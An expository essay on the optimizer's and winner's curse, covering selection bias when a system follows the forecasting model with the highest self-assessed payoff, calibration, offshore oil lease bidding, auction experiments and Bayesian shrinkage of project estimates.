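# Choosing the forecaster with the highest self-assessment: why its forecast is biased upward and how to keep it accurate

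## Why the highest forecast tends to be too high

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worth less than its estimate. The name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis, which ranks options by their calculated value. The winner's curse is the same tendency in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize's value. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, notes that the two have a similar mathematical structure. He also points out that people subject to the optimizer's curse aren't necessarily deciding badly. The option with the highest estimate may well be the best choice available, and the mistake is believing the estimate afterwards.

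The same thing happens when a system takes advice from $k$ predictive models. In each case, every model forecasts the relevant quantities, recommends the action that is best under its own forecast, and reports the payoff that action would bring if the forecast were correct. *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) calls this the model's self-assessed payoff. In one of the paper's examples, a model forecasts the return of each asset and picks the portfolio with the highest predicted return that the budget and risk limits allow. The self-assessed payoff is the portfolio's predicted return, and the realized payoff is what the portfolio actually earns.

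The system then follows whichever model has the highest self-assessed payoff. A model's selection event is the set of cases in which the system follows that model. The selection bias is the average self-assessed payoff of the model followed, minus the average realized payoff of its action.

A model is self-consistent if its average self-assessed payoff, over all cases, equals the average realized payoff of the actions it recommends. This is a modest requirement, and many models don't meet it. Even if every model does, Globus-Harris and colleagues expect self-consistency to disappear once the system starts choosing among them, because it chooses a model when that model's self-assessment is unusually high.

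### Three options worth nothing

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with a random error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), so each estimate is unbiased. But the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, and the largest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85, so on average the decision-maker expects 0.85 from an option worth zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through the same example.

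The three estimates might come from three models, or from a single model that compares three actions before recommending one. In that case, the model's self-assessed payoff is already 0.85 too high on average, so the model isn't self-consistent even though its estimate for each action is right on average. Selection can therefore inflate a report twice, first when the model picks its action and again when the system picks the model.

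There is an inequality behind this. Write $s_i$ for the report of model $i$. In every single case the highest report is at least as large as the report of model 1, at least as large as the report of model 2, and so on. Averaging over cases preserves this, so

$$E[\max_i s_i] \;\ge\; \max_i E[s_i].$$

The expected value of the highest report is at least as large as the highest expected value of any single model's report, and it is strictly larger unless one model has the highest report (or ties for it) in every case. With the three worthless options, the expected value of the highest estimate is 0.85, although each option's expected value is zero.

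The inequality concerns only reports, so it doesn't explain the curse by itself. A system that follows the right model in each case should earn more than any one model earns alone, which is the reason for having several models. The gap between the two sides could therefore be a real gain, an illusion, or some of each. Which it is depends on the sense in which the forecasts are accurate, and on how the information behind one forecast bears on the payoff of another.

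### Three meanings of "accurate"

People who call a forecast accurate on average can mean at least three things.

The weakest is that the average forecast equals the average outcome over all cases. This doesn't constrain the error in any particular subset of cases, including those where a forecast is selected, so the selected forecast can be too high or too low on average. Suppose two actions each have a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal chance, independently of one another. Each action has a model whose forecast is 0.6 when the payoff will be 1 and 0.4 when it will be 0. Each model's average forecast is 0.5, which matches the average payoff. Choosing the action with the higher forecast gives a payoff of 1 unless both payoffs are 0, so the average payoff is 0.75. The average selected forecast is only 0.55, which is too low by 0.20.

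In a second sense, a forecast is unbiased if its errors average out to zero whatever the option's true value. The estimates for the three worthless options are of this kind, so selecting the highest one introduces bias here too. Smith and Winkler proved that for such estimates the expected disappointment is never negative.

The third meaning is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the cases in which it forecasts a value $v$, the average outcome is $v$. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) quotes the standard statement, which the statistician Philip Dawid gave in 1982. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent probability, about 30 percent happen in the long run.

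Forecasts are unbiased given the true value if, among options with the same true value, the average forecast equals that value. They are calibrated if, among options with the same forecast, the average true value equals that forecast. Suppose true values vary across options with a standard normal distribution, and an analyst's estimate equals the true value plus independent standard normal noise. The estimate is unbiased given the true value, but it isn't calibrated. Options with an estimate of 2 have an average true value of 1, because an estimate that high usually includes positive noise. A calibrated forecast would be half the estimate, but it would be biased given the true value, since an option worth 2 would get a forecast of 1 on average.

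A noisy forecast cannot have both properties. If forecasts equal the truth on average for each true value, noise makes them vary more than the true values do. But for the truth to equal the forecast on average for each forecast value, forecasts can vary no more than the true values do.

Of the two, a decision-maker should want accuracy given the estimates, because the estimates are available at the time of choice and the true values are not. Smith and Winkler make this argument in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

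Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows how much this can matter. He simulated 100,000 true effects from a known distribution, with one noisy observation of each, and used a standard testing procedure that selected 932 of them as striking. He then computed 95 percent intervals in two ways. Intervals centred on the raw observations contained the true effect in 95.1 percent of all 100,000 cases, but in only 65.4 percent of the selected ones. Intervals that used the actual distribution of effects contained the true effect in 95.3 percent of the selected cases (888 of 932).

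### When calibration survives and when it fails

Calibration survives selection if payoffs and forecasts are independent across options. In the earlier example, two actions each pay 1 or 0 with equal chance, independently. This time each model receives a signal about its own action that is right 80 percent of the time. Each model reports 0.8 after a high signal and 0.2 after a low one, so both are calibrated. At least one report is 0.8 in three quarters of the cases, so the report that the system follows averages $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. The signal about one action carries no information about the other, so an action with a report of 0.8 pays 0.8 on average whether or not its report was the highest. The realized payoff therefore also averages 0.65. Either model alone would have earned 0.5 on average, so selection produces a real gain of 0.15.

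This means that a remark by Globus-Harris and colleagues doesn't hold in every case. They write that selection would bias the chosen report upward even if the forecasts were independent and unbiased. That applies to estimates like those of the three worthless options, whose errors are independent of the truth, but it would be wrong for calibrated forecasts of unrelated payoffs.

The next example changes only one thing: both models now forecast the same payoff, which is 1 or 0 with equal chance. Each model receives its own signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and the two signals' errors are independent given the payoff. Each model again reports 0.8 after a high signal and 0.2 after a low one. Each is still calibrated, because a high signal comes up in half of all cases and the payoff is 1 in 80 percent of those. The system follows the higher report and tosses a coin if the reports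 tie.

Both signals are high with probability 0.64 if the payoff is 1 and with probability 0.04 if it is 0, so both are high in 34 percent of all cases. The payoff is 1 in $0.32/0.34$, or 94.1 percent, of these cases. By symmetry, both signals are low in another 34 percent of cases, and then the payoff is 1 only 5.9 percent of the time. The signals disagree in the remaining 32 percent. Because they are equally reliable, they cancel out, and the payoff is 1 half the time.

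| Signals | Share of cases | Report followed | Average payoff | Report minus payoff | Contribution to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.34 | 0.8 | 0.941 | −0.141 | −0.048 |
| One high, one low | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| Both low | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| All cases | 1 | 0.596 | 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

The reports followed average 0.596, while the average payoff is 0.5, so the bias is 0.096. When the models agree, both reports are too close to 0.5 because each leaves out the other model's evidence. The reports are too low when both models predict a high payoff and too high when both predict a low one, and these errors cancel exactly. The entire bias therefore comes from cases where the models disagree, because the rule always follows the higher report even though the evidence is evenly split.

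The system also gains nothing by choosing here, since the payoff is the same whichever model it follows. Whenever all models forecast one common payoff, the selection bias is the expected maximum of the reports minus the average payoff. If every model is unbiased on average, this difference is never negative, by the inequality above.

An inflated report can do harm even if it doesn't change the payoff of the recommended action, because the system may reject a better alternative. When the system follows a report of 0.8, the payoff averages only 0.727. If it is also offered a sure alternative worth 0.75, it will turn the alternative down in 66 percent of cases and lose a little on average each time.

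Replacing one of the two models with a better-informed one doesn't remove the bias. If the new model receives both signals and correctly reports 0.941, 0.5 or 0.059, the higher of the two reports still averages 0.596. The system follows the better-informed model in half the cases, where the average report and average payoff are both 0.8. In the other half it follows the weaker model, and the average report is 0.392 while the average payoff is 0.2. The better-informed model is still accurate when the system follows it. All of the bias comes from the weaker model, which the system follows exactly when that model's report is too high.

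Most real situations lie between unrelated payoffs and a single common one. Senn (2008) studied such a case, building on Dawid's puzzle about whether a forecast should change when its subject was selected for an extreme result. As Yekutieli summarizes it, Senn considers a class of drugs and asks about the effect of the one with the best trial average. The other drugs' results are irrelevant to this forecast if the true effects are independent draws from a known distribution, but they matter if the drugs share a class effect, because a good drug is then evidence of a good class.

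Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, extended this to errors that are also partly shared, and derived a formula for the bias. In their model, each forecast is calibrated given its own observation, and the decision-maker looks at the option with the highest observation. The true values have variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. A share $\gamma^2$ of the variance in true values and a share $\eta^2$ of the noise variance are particular to each option, and the rest is common to all. The forecast for the option with the highest observation is too high on average if $\eta^2 > \gamma^2$, too low if $\eta^2 < \gamma^2$, and unbiased if the two are equal.

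The highest forecast is biased upward if errors are less widely shared across options than true values are. The other options' lower observations are then evidence that the common level is lower than the highest observation alone would suggest, so the forecast should come down. If errors are more widely shared than true values, the lower observations are evidence that the common error was small or negative, and the highest forecast is too low. If both are shared to the same degree, the bias is zero. One of the paper's examples has ten options, a noise standard deviation of 2, independent errors, and half the variance of true values in common. A typical highest observation is 3.25. The forecast from that observation alone is $3.25/5 = 0.65$, but the correct forecast, given that it was the highest of ten, is 0.40.

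### The condition under which a chosen forecast is accurate

A chosen forecast is accurate if each model's forecast is the expected payoff given everything the selection depends on. All of these examples follow this rule.

To prove it, let $S$ stand for everything that determines which model the system follows: all $k$ reports, plus the coin that breaks ties. Let $R_i$ be the realized payoff of model $i$'s action, and let $I$ be the model that the system follows. Suppose that $s_i = E[R_i \mid S]$ for every model. Take all the cases that share one particular value of $S$. The system follows the same model in every one of them, because $S$ determines the choice. The average payoff in this group is therefore the average of that model's $R_i$, and by assumption this equals the model's report. In symbols,

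$$E[R_I \mid S] = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{I=i\}\,E[R_i \mid S] = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{I=i\}\,s_i = s_I.$$

The followed report matches the average payoff within every such group, so it also matches on average over any collection of groups. The selection bias is therefore zero over all the groups together. Model $i$ is accurate on average over the groups in which the system follows it. The followed report is also calibrated, because the average payoff is $v$ over the groups in which that report equals $v$.

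A reader of Gelman's post objected that the curse seemed to contradict the tower property, the rule that averaging conditional averages gives the overall average. The proof uses this same rule. The reader also resolved the objection by pointing out that the rule applies to true conditional averages, while the decision-maker has only estimates.

The three worthless options fail the condition because the expected payoff is zero whatever the estimates are, and the estimates aren't zero. The two independent actions meet it because the other report is irrelevant, so a forecast that is right given its own signal is also right given both. The two models with a common payoff fail it because, after reports of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected payoff is 0.5, which neither model reported. If both models reported the expected payoff given both signals, their reports would always be equal and would average 0.5.

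Dawid argued that selection should not affect Bayesian forecasts because they are "already fully conditioned on the data". The word "fully" is important because, as Lu and Deng also point out, the bias vanishes if the forecast uses all the observations but can appear if it uses only the winner's.

The condition also assumes that selection only filters cases. An example of Yekutieli's shows why the prediction has to start from the population of cases that selection produces. Students' true abilities follow a standard normal distribution, each student's test score equals ability plus standard normal noise, and colleges admit everyone who scores above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the same as for any student with that score. But suppose all students could retake the test, with new noise each time, until they passed. Weak students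 would then be as common among the passing scores as they are in the population, and the right prediction after a score of 1 would drop to about 0.10.

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call this stronger kind of accuracy cross-calibration. A forecaster is cross-calibrated if its forecasts remain accurate given what the other forecasters predict, which they show is a stricter requirement than calibration. They build on a test by Feinberg and Stewart, which groups cases by the range each forecaster's prediction falls in and checks outcomes within each combination of ranges. With a single forecaster, the test reduces to the ordinary check of calibration (*On Comparison Of Experts*, 2017).

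Checking every profile takes a lot of data. Two forecasters with five ranges each already produce 25 profiles, some of them rare, and each additional forecaster with five ranges multiplies that number by five. When Strähl and Ziegel simulated a cross-calibrated forecaster, the test confirmed the cross-calibration in 11 percent of runs after 10,000 rounds and in 85 percent after a million.

In principle, a forecast can be trained to be accurate given the other forecasters' reports. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives a short argument that training it to minimize loss, with those reports among its inputs, achieves this if there are enough labelled outcomes.

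An unbiased choice doesn't require the full condition, though. It is enough for each model to be self-consistent on the cases where the system selects it, which makes $k$ requirements, one for each model, however many profiles there are. This is consistency conditional on selection, which Globus-Harris and colleagues aimed to produce by correcting each model on those cases.

The weaker property can hold without the stronger one. In the example with the common payoff, subtracting 0.096 from every report of both models leaves the system's choices unchanged, lowers the average followed report to 0.5, and removes the selection bias. But the payoff averages 0.727 when the followed report is 0.704, and 0.059 when it is 0.104. Each model's reports are also now too low over all cases, averaging 0.404.

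### What makes the bias larger

The bias grows with the number of candidates, though each further candidate adds less than the one before. For options of equal true value with independent, unbiased normal estimates, the table from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reprints gives an expected disappointment of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. In the example with the common payoff, the bias rises from 0.096 with two calibrated models to 0.144 with three and 0.268 with ten. It can never exceed 0.3, because no report exceeds 0.8 and the average payoff stays at 0.5.

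Noise also increases the bias. For unbiased estimates of equally good options, the bias of the highest estimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. With calibrated models, more noise can instead reduce the bias, because a calibrated model with a poor signal makes forecasts close to the base rate. If the signals in the two-model example are right with probability $q$, the bias is $2q(1-q)(q-\tfrac12)$, which is the chance that the models disagree times the amount by which the higher forecast then overshoots. The bias is zero for useless or perfect signals and peaks at a $q$ of about 0.79, so the example's 80 percent signals are close to the worst case.

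The bias is largest when the options are nearly tied, because noise then determines which one has the highest estimate. Suppose three options are worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.85 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.54 at $\Delta = 1$, 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$ and 0.07 at $\Delta = 3$. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33 to 98 percent. The original paper gave 0.22 for $\Delta = 1$ because of a simulation error, so the bias persists at wider separations than its readers would think.

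Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, find the same pattern in the reliability of intervals. In their simulations, an ordinary 90 percent interval for the winning candidate contained the true value in under 1 percent of datasets with no signal, 78 percent with a medium signal and 89 percent with a strong one. In another simulation, the best candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had a true value of zero. The interval contained the winner's true value 85 percent of the time overall, but 94 percent of the time when the best candidate won and never when another candidate did.

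Selection usually adds less bias when the estimates share errors. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the higher estimate is half a unit too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, choosing the higher one adds no bias. If they always err in opposite directions, the higher estimate is always a full unit too high. Two appraisals of the same oil field that rely on one figure for the oil in the ground share any error in that figure. That error may make both badly wrong, but choosing the higher appraisal doesn't increase it.

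## Oil leases: bidders who allow for having won

In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, published an explanation of why oil companies had earned so little in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government sells offshore drilling leases by sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Companies can survey a tract before the sale but can't drill on it, so their estimates of its value differ widely, even though the oil is worth about the same to whoever pumps it. Economists call this kind of sale a common-value auction.

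Suppose each company's estimate is right on average and companies with higher estimates bid more. The winner will then usually be the company whose geologists overestimated the most. Oren and Williams (1975) examined this hypothesis with a model in *On Competitive Bidding*, and their results supported the engineers' claim. The earlier example of two models with a common payoff has the same structure.

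Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, points out that a winner can be cursed in two ways. It may pay more than the tract is worth, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected. Selection bias can therefore be large even if the winner makes money.

### What the companies earned

Capen and his colleagues wrote that, leaving aside the cheap leases from before 1950, the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union". They also showed that the highest serious bid on a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent.

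Thaler, who reports these figures, concedes that they don't prove anyone bid irrationally. They suggest that estimates varied a lot, which makes a large winner's curse possible. But a company that had fully allowed for the curse could still have outbid its rivals by a wide margin.

The returns are also hard to interpret. Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen studied 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and, using a discount rate of 12.5 percent, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Only 22 percent of the leases were profitable. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, used a real discount rate of 5 percent, assumed constant real oil prices, and found that the companies made money.

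A more direct test is whether a company would have earned more by bidding less. Hendricks and colleagues multiplied all of a company's bids by a single factor, held its rivals' bids fixed, and calculated what it would have earned. Of 18 companies and consortia, 12 would have done best with a factor below one. The median best factor was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15. Some of this variation may be due to luck, since the test uses the outcomes of particular leases. Hendricks and colleagues concluded that most companies seemed to know their estimates were too high on the tracts they won, but that some underestimated by how much.

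### Correcting the estimate before bidding

The remedy is for each bidder to assume, before bidding, that its own estimate is the highest. It then computes the tract's expected value given its estimate and that assumption, and uses the result as its valuation. It can do this without seeing any rival's estimate. The assumption may be false, but if a rival has a higher estimate, that rival will probably win and the bidder's own valuation won't matter.

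Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, give the formula for the auctions they ran in the laboratory. Each bidder receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within $\varepsilon$ dollars of the true value $V$. The highest of $n$ such estimates exceeds the true value by $\frac{n-1}{n+1}\varepsilon$ on average. For a bidder with estimate $x$, not too close to the ends of the range of possible values, this gives

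$$E[V \mid x \text{ is the highest of } n] = x - \frac{n-1}{n+1}\,\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $30 and the estimate is $100, the tract's expected value is $82 with four bidders and $77.50 with seven.

A bidder who bid this corrected value would only break even on average, so it should bid less to make a profit. This further reduction is ordinary bid shading. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy, the bid is close to $x - \varepsilon$, or $70 in this example. With four bidders, $18 of the $30 reduction corrects the estimate and $12 is shading. With seven, the correction is $22.50 and the shading is $7.50.

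An oil company needs both reductions, but a predictive model needs only the correction for having won, because it pays nothing when the system follows it. Any shading would make the model's self-assessed payoff too low.

Bidders can also overcorrect when several groups each make their own adjustment. Capen told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that in the early 1960s Atlantic won nearly everything it had bid on at one sale and strained its budget for a couple of years. Before the next sale, Campbell cut the bids by about 30 percent. Meanwhile, the geologists lowered their estimated chance of success and the geophysicists shrank the targets, each group unaware of the others' changes. The bids were so low that the company bought nothing. Atlantic then built a simulation of the bidding with 20,000 trials, and Capen said the company used the resulting strategy for more than 30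 years, starting in 1967. Bids were typically about 30 percent of estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

### The same correction for two models

In the two-model example, each model reports 0.8 after a high signal and 0.2 after a low one. To correct its report for either signal, a model has to calculate the average payoff in the cases where it receives that signal and the system follows that model.

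Take a model with a high signal. The system follows it if the other signal is low, which has probability 0.16, and the payoff then averages 0.5. If both signals are high, the system follows it after half the coin tosses. That has probability 0.17, and the payoff averages 0.941. The corrected report is therefore

$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.5 + 0.17 \times 0.941}{0.16 + 0.17} = \frac{0.24}{0.33} = 0.727.$$

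The system follows a model with a low signal only if the other signal is also low, so a report of 0.2 becomes 0.059.

Both models make the same correction, so the one with the higher report still has the higher report, and ties remain ties. The system makes the same choices as before. It follows a report of 0.727 in 66 percent of cases and a report of 0.059 in the other 34 percent, so the average report it follows is

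$$0.66 \times 0.727 + 0.34 \times 0.059 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5.$$

This equals the average payoff, so the selection bias is zero. The correction also makes each report equal the average payoff in the cases where the system follows that report, which subtracting 0.096 from every report does not. If the system also has a sure alternative worth 0.75, it now correctly takes that alternative when the best report is 0.727.

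The corrected reports are no longer good forecasts over all cases, though. Each model's reports average 0.393, while the payoff averages 0.5. The reports also leave out useful information. A followed report of 0.727 covers both the cases where the models agree, in which the payoff averages 0.941, and the cases where they disagree, in which it averages 0.5. A system that saw both signals would follow the models only when both signals were high and otherwise take the alternative, earning 0.815 on average, compared with 0.75.

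### What a bidder has to know

The correction depends on the number of rivals. A report of 0.8 should be corrected to 0.727 with two models, 0.670 with three and 0.528 with ten. Bidders for oil leases often don't know this number. Some federal offshore leases receive more than a dozen bids and many receive none, according to *A Model for the Distribution of the Number of Bids on Federal Offshore Oil Leases*.

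This uncertainty may explain one of the main pieces of evidence for the curse. Hendricks and colleagues found that, in previously unexplored areas, average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. The companies may have ignored the curse, or they may have corrected for the number of rivals they expected, which would make their valuations too high on crowded tracts and too low on the others. The paper presents the two explanations as equally plausible.

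A bidder also has to know how its rivals' information relates to its own. If both models received the same signal, their reports would always tie, and winning the coin toss would give no information about the payoff. The same is true if the payoffs are unrelated, as in the earlier example. In both cases 0.8 would be the right report, and lowering it to 0.727 would introduce an error. A model can't tell from its own forecasts and outcomes which situation it is in, because in all of them 80 percent of its high signals are followed by a payoff of 1.

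The right correction also depends on whether rivals correct their reports. Suppose only one of the two models does. After a high signal it reports 0.727, so it loses whenever the other model also has a high signal and reports 0.8. It wins only when its own signal is high and the other model's is low. The payoff then averages 0.5, so even the corrected report is too high. The system follows the uncorrected model in 84 percent of cases, and the overall bias falls only from 0.096 to 0.084.

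An oil company has a similar problem if it alone lowers its bids, because it will win few leases. Thaler suggests that it may do better to explain the winner's curse to its competitors, so that everyone bids less, and notes that Capen and his colleagues did this by publishing. Capen recalls that Atlantic's head of research called it "legalized collusion".

### Whether people make the correction

*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports an experiment with 419 business students in 12 classes. The students bid on jars of coins or paper clips, and each jar was worth $8. They bid in groups of 4 to 26, knew how many people they were bidding against, and got no feedback until the end. Their estimates of the value were too low, averaging $5.13, which should have protected the winners from overpaying. Yet the winning bid averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions,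 so the winners lost $2.01 on average.

The students did bid below their estimates, and the average bid was only about 41 percent of the average estimate. But group size had no significant effect on individual bids. A few extremely high bids strongly affected the average winning bid, so the size of the loss is less reliable than the finding that students didn't adjust for the number of rivals.

Samuelson and Bazerman later posed a problem with only one bidder. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50 percent more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer at least that high. If they accept an offer of $B$, the company is worth $B/2$ to them on average and therefore $3B/4$ to the buyer, so every positive offer loses money on average. Over 90 percent of subjects still made a positive offer. In a follow-up with real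 payments and feedback after each of 20 rounds, only 5 of 69 students learned to offer a dollar or less. Since there were no competing bids, this suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out what acceptance would imply about the company's value.

The laboratory auctions that Kagel and Levin describe gave bidders more practice. Bidders started with a cash balance, received an estimate of the item's value with a known margin of error, and saw all the bids and estimates and the true value after each auction. Beginners still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, when equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90. Of the winning bids, 82 percent were above the item's expected value given the highest estimate, and 40 percent of the bidders went bankrupt and had to stop.

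Experience helped, but it didn't carry over well to larger groups. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) studied people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, they made an average profit of $4.32, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, compared with an equilibrium profit of $4.82. Bidders had raised their bids when they faced more competition, although they should have made a larger correction for winning.

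The researchers also announced the lowest estimate in some auctions. If bidders allow properly for having won, this should raise the price, by a predicted $1.78 in the larger groups. Instead, it lowered the price by $1.79, presumably because overoptimistic bidders saw the lowest estimate and realized their mistake.

Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that bidders who could lose no more than their starting balance had a reason to gamble. Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, ran versions that gave bidders income from other auctions and had them agree to work off any remaining debt. The results were largely the same. Starting balances were also generally large enough that overbidding didn't pay, so limited losses probably don't explain the result.

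With much more practice, people can largely overcome the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, found that "super-experienced" bidders did so, and that their bids responded to changes in the auction as equilibrium theory predicts. But not all improvement in such experiments comes from learning. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that average profits became positive partly because the worst bidders had gone bankrupt, and that profits remained far below the equilibrium level. Professional experience doesn't necessarily transfer to the laboratory. Construction managers did no better than students in an experimental version of contract bidding, and the experimenters suspected that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade.

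Later field evidence is more favourable to the oil companies. In *Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts*, Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon (2025) cite 2003 work by Hendricks and others, which found that companies bid rationally in offshore sales. Their own study of New Mexico leases from 1994 to 2015 found that bids were much too low. The average profit from a lease was more than five times its price, and a bidder could have doubled its expected profit by tripling its bids if its rivals had kept theirs the same. Martin and colleagues suspect collusion, though their tests can't prove it. Low bids are weak evidence that companies have corrected their estimates, because companies also bid low to leave room for profit or because they are colluding.

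## Project appraisal: shrinking estimates towards a prior

Unlike an oil company, which has to guess what its rivals' geologists found, a manager choosing among projects inside one company can see every estimate and use them all in the correction. Smith and Winkler, who studied this situation in 2006, define a project's true value as the expected value analysts would calculate with unlimited time and money. An actual study might cost $50,000, while finding the true value would cost millions, so the study's estimates contain errors.

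### Why unbiased estimates lead to disappointment

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of project $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Suppose each estimate is right on average whatever the true values are, and let $c$ be the project with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler proved that the expected disappointment, $E[V_c - \mu_c]$, is never negative.

The proof, which Ben-Haim sets out, compares the chosen project with the one that is truly best, $b$. The best project's true value is at least as high as the chosen project's, and its estimate is no higher. Therefore

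$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The last term averages zero because the estimate for $b$ is unbiased, so the first term averages at least zero. The errors don't have to be normal or independent. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the expected disappointment is zero only if the decision-maker is certain to choose the best project.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which grows with the number of projects, as in the earlier examples.

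### Deriving the correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a distribution describing how true values vary before anyone has studied a particular project. Suppose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the density of a true value $\mu$ given its estimate $V$ is proportional to

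$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\mu$, so this distribution, called the posterior, is also normal, and its mean is at its peak. At the peak, $(\mu-m)/\tau^2 = (V-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the posterior mean:

$$\hat\mu = m + \alpha\,(V-m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This moves the estimate towards the prior mean, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between projects. If the noise is small, $\alpha$ is close to one and the estimate barely moves.

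If there are three projects, the prior mean is zero, and the prior and the noise each have a standard deviation of one, then the estimates have a variance of 2 and the highest of the three averages $0.846 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.20$. Since $\alpha$ is one half, the chosen project is worth 0.60 on average. A manager who believes the highest estimate therefore overestimates the project's value by 0.60 on average, and halving every estimate removes this bias.

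Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so the manager chooses the same project and earns the same amount. Someone who knew the true values would earn 0.85 on average, 0.25 more than the manager. The gap exists because the estimates are noisy, and shrinking them can't close it.

If the prior is correct, choosing the project with the highest adjusted figure doesn't bring the upward bias back. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, because the adjusted figures are just another set of estimates. But with a correct prior, each adjusted figure is the project's expected value given all the estimates, which is the condition under which a chosen forecast is accurate.

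### Unequal noise changes the choice

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which project ranks first. Suppose the prior is as before, but project A's noise has a variance of 0.25 and project B's has a variance of 4. The correction multiplies A's estimate by 0.8 and B's by 0.2. If the estimates are 1.2 for A and 2 for B, the adjusted values are 0.96 and 0.40, so A now ranks above B.

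On average over many such pairs, a manager who follows the higher raw estimate expects 1.00 and gets 0.32. A manager who follows the higher adjusted estimate expects 0.40 and gets 0.40. The two rules lead to different choices in about 20 percent of cases.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that, with a correct prior, choosing the project with the highest posterior mean does at least as well on average as any other rule based on the same estimates. This is because the average true value of the chosen projects equals the average of their posterior means, whatever rule the manager uses.

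### Dawid's puzzle

The factor $\alpha$ depends on the noise and the prior, but not on how many projects the manager compared or whether this one ranked first. Dawid pointed this out in 1994 with the example of choosing the crop variety with the highest yield in an agricultural trial. A Bayesian who has specified such a prior makes the same forecast for that variety as if it had been picked in advance. Classical statisticians insist on an adjustment, because in repeated trials of the same varieties the highest observed yield tends to exceed the true yield of the variety that produced it.

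Senn (2008) checked the Bayesian claim by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. In each run he drew ten true effects from a standard normal distribution and added noise with a variance of 4, so that $\alpha$ was 0.2. He picked one of the ten at random in 500 runs, and the one with the highest observed effect in another 500. The slope of true effects against observed effects was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest picks. The highest picks had larger true effects on average, but a given observed effect predicted the same true effect in both groups.

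The classical claim is also correct, because it concerns a different average. If the true values of the three projects are all fixed at zero, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and half of it is still 0.42 too high on average. If the true values are fixed at −2, 0 and 2, the highest estimate averages 2.05 and the chosen project is worth about 1.84 on average, so the halved estimate is about 0.8 too low. The halved estimate is biased for most fixed sets of true values, but these biases average to zero over true values drawn from the prior.

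*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal condition under which selection leaves the posterior unchanged. The paper calls this condition joint selection: each case has its own true value and its own estimate, and the pair is kept or discarded according to the estimate. Among the kept pairs, the joint density of true value and estimate is divided by the probability of being kept, and so is the density of the estimate alone. The posterior is the joint density divided by the density of the estimate, so the probability of being kept cancels.

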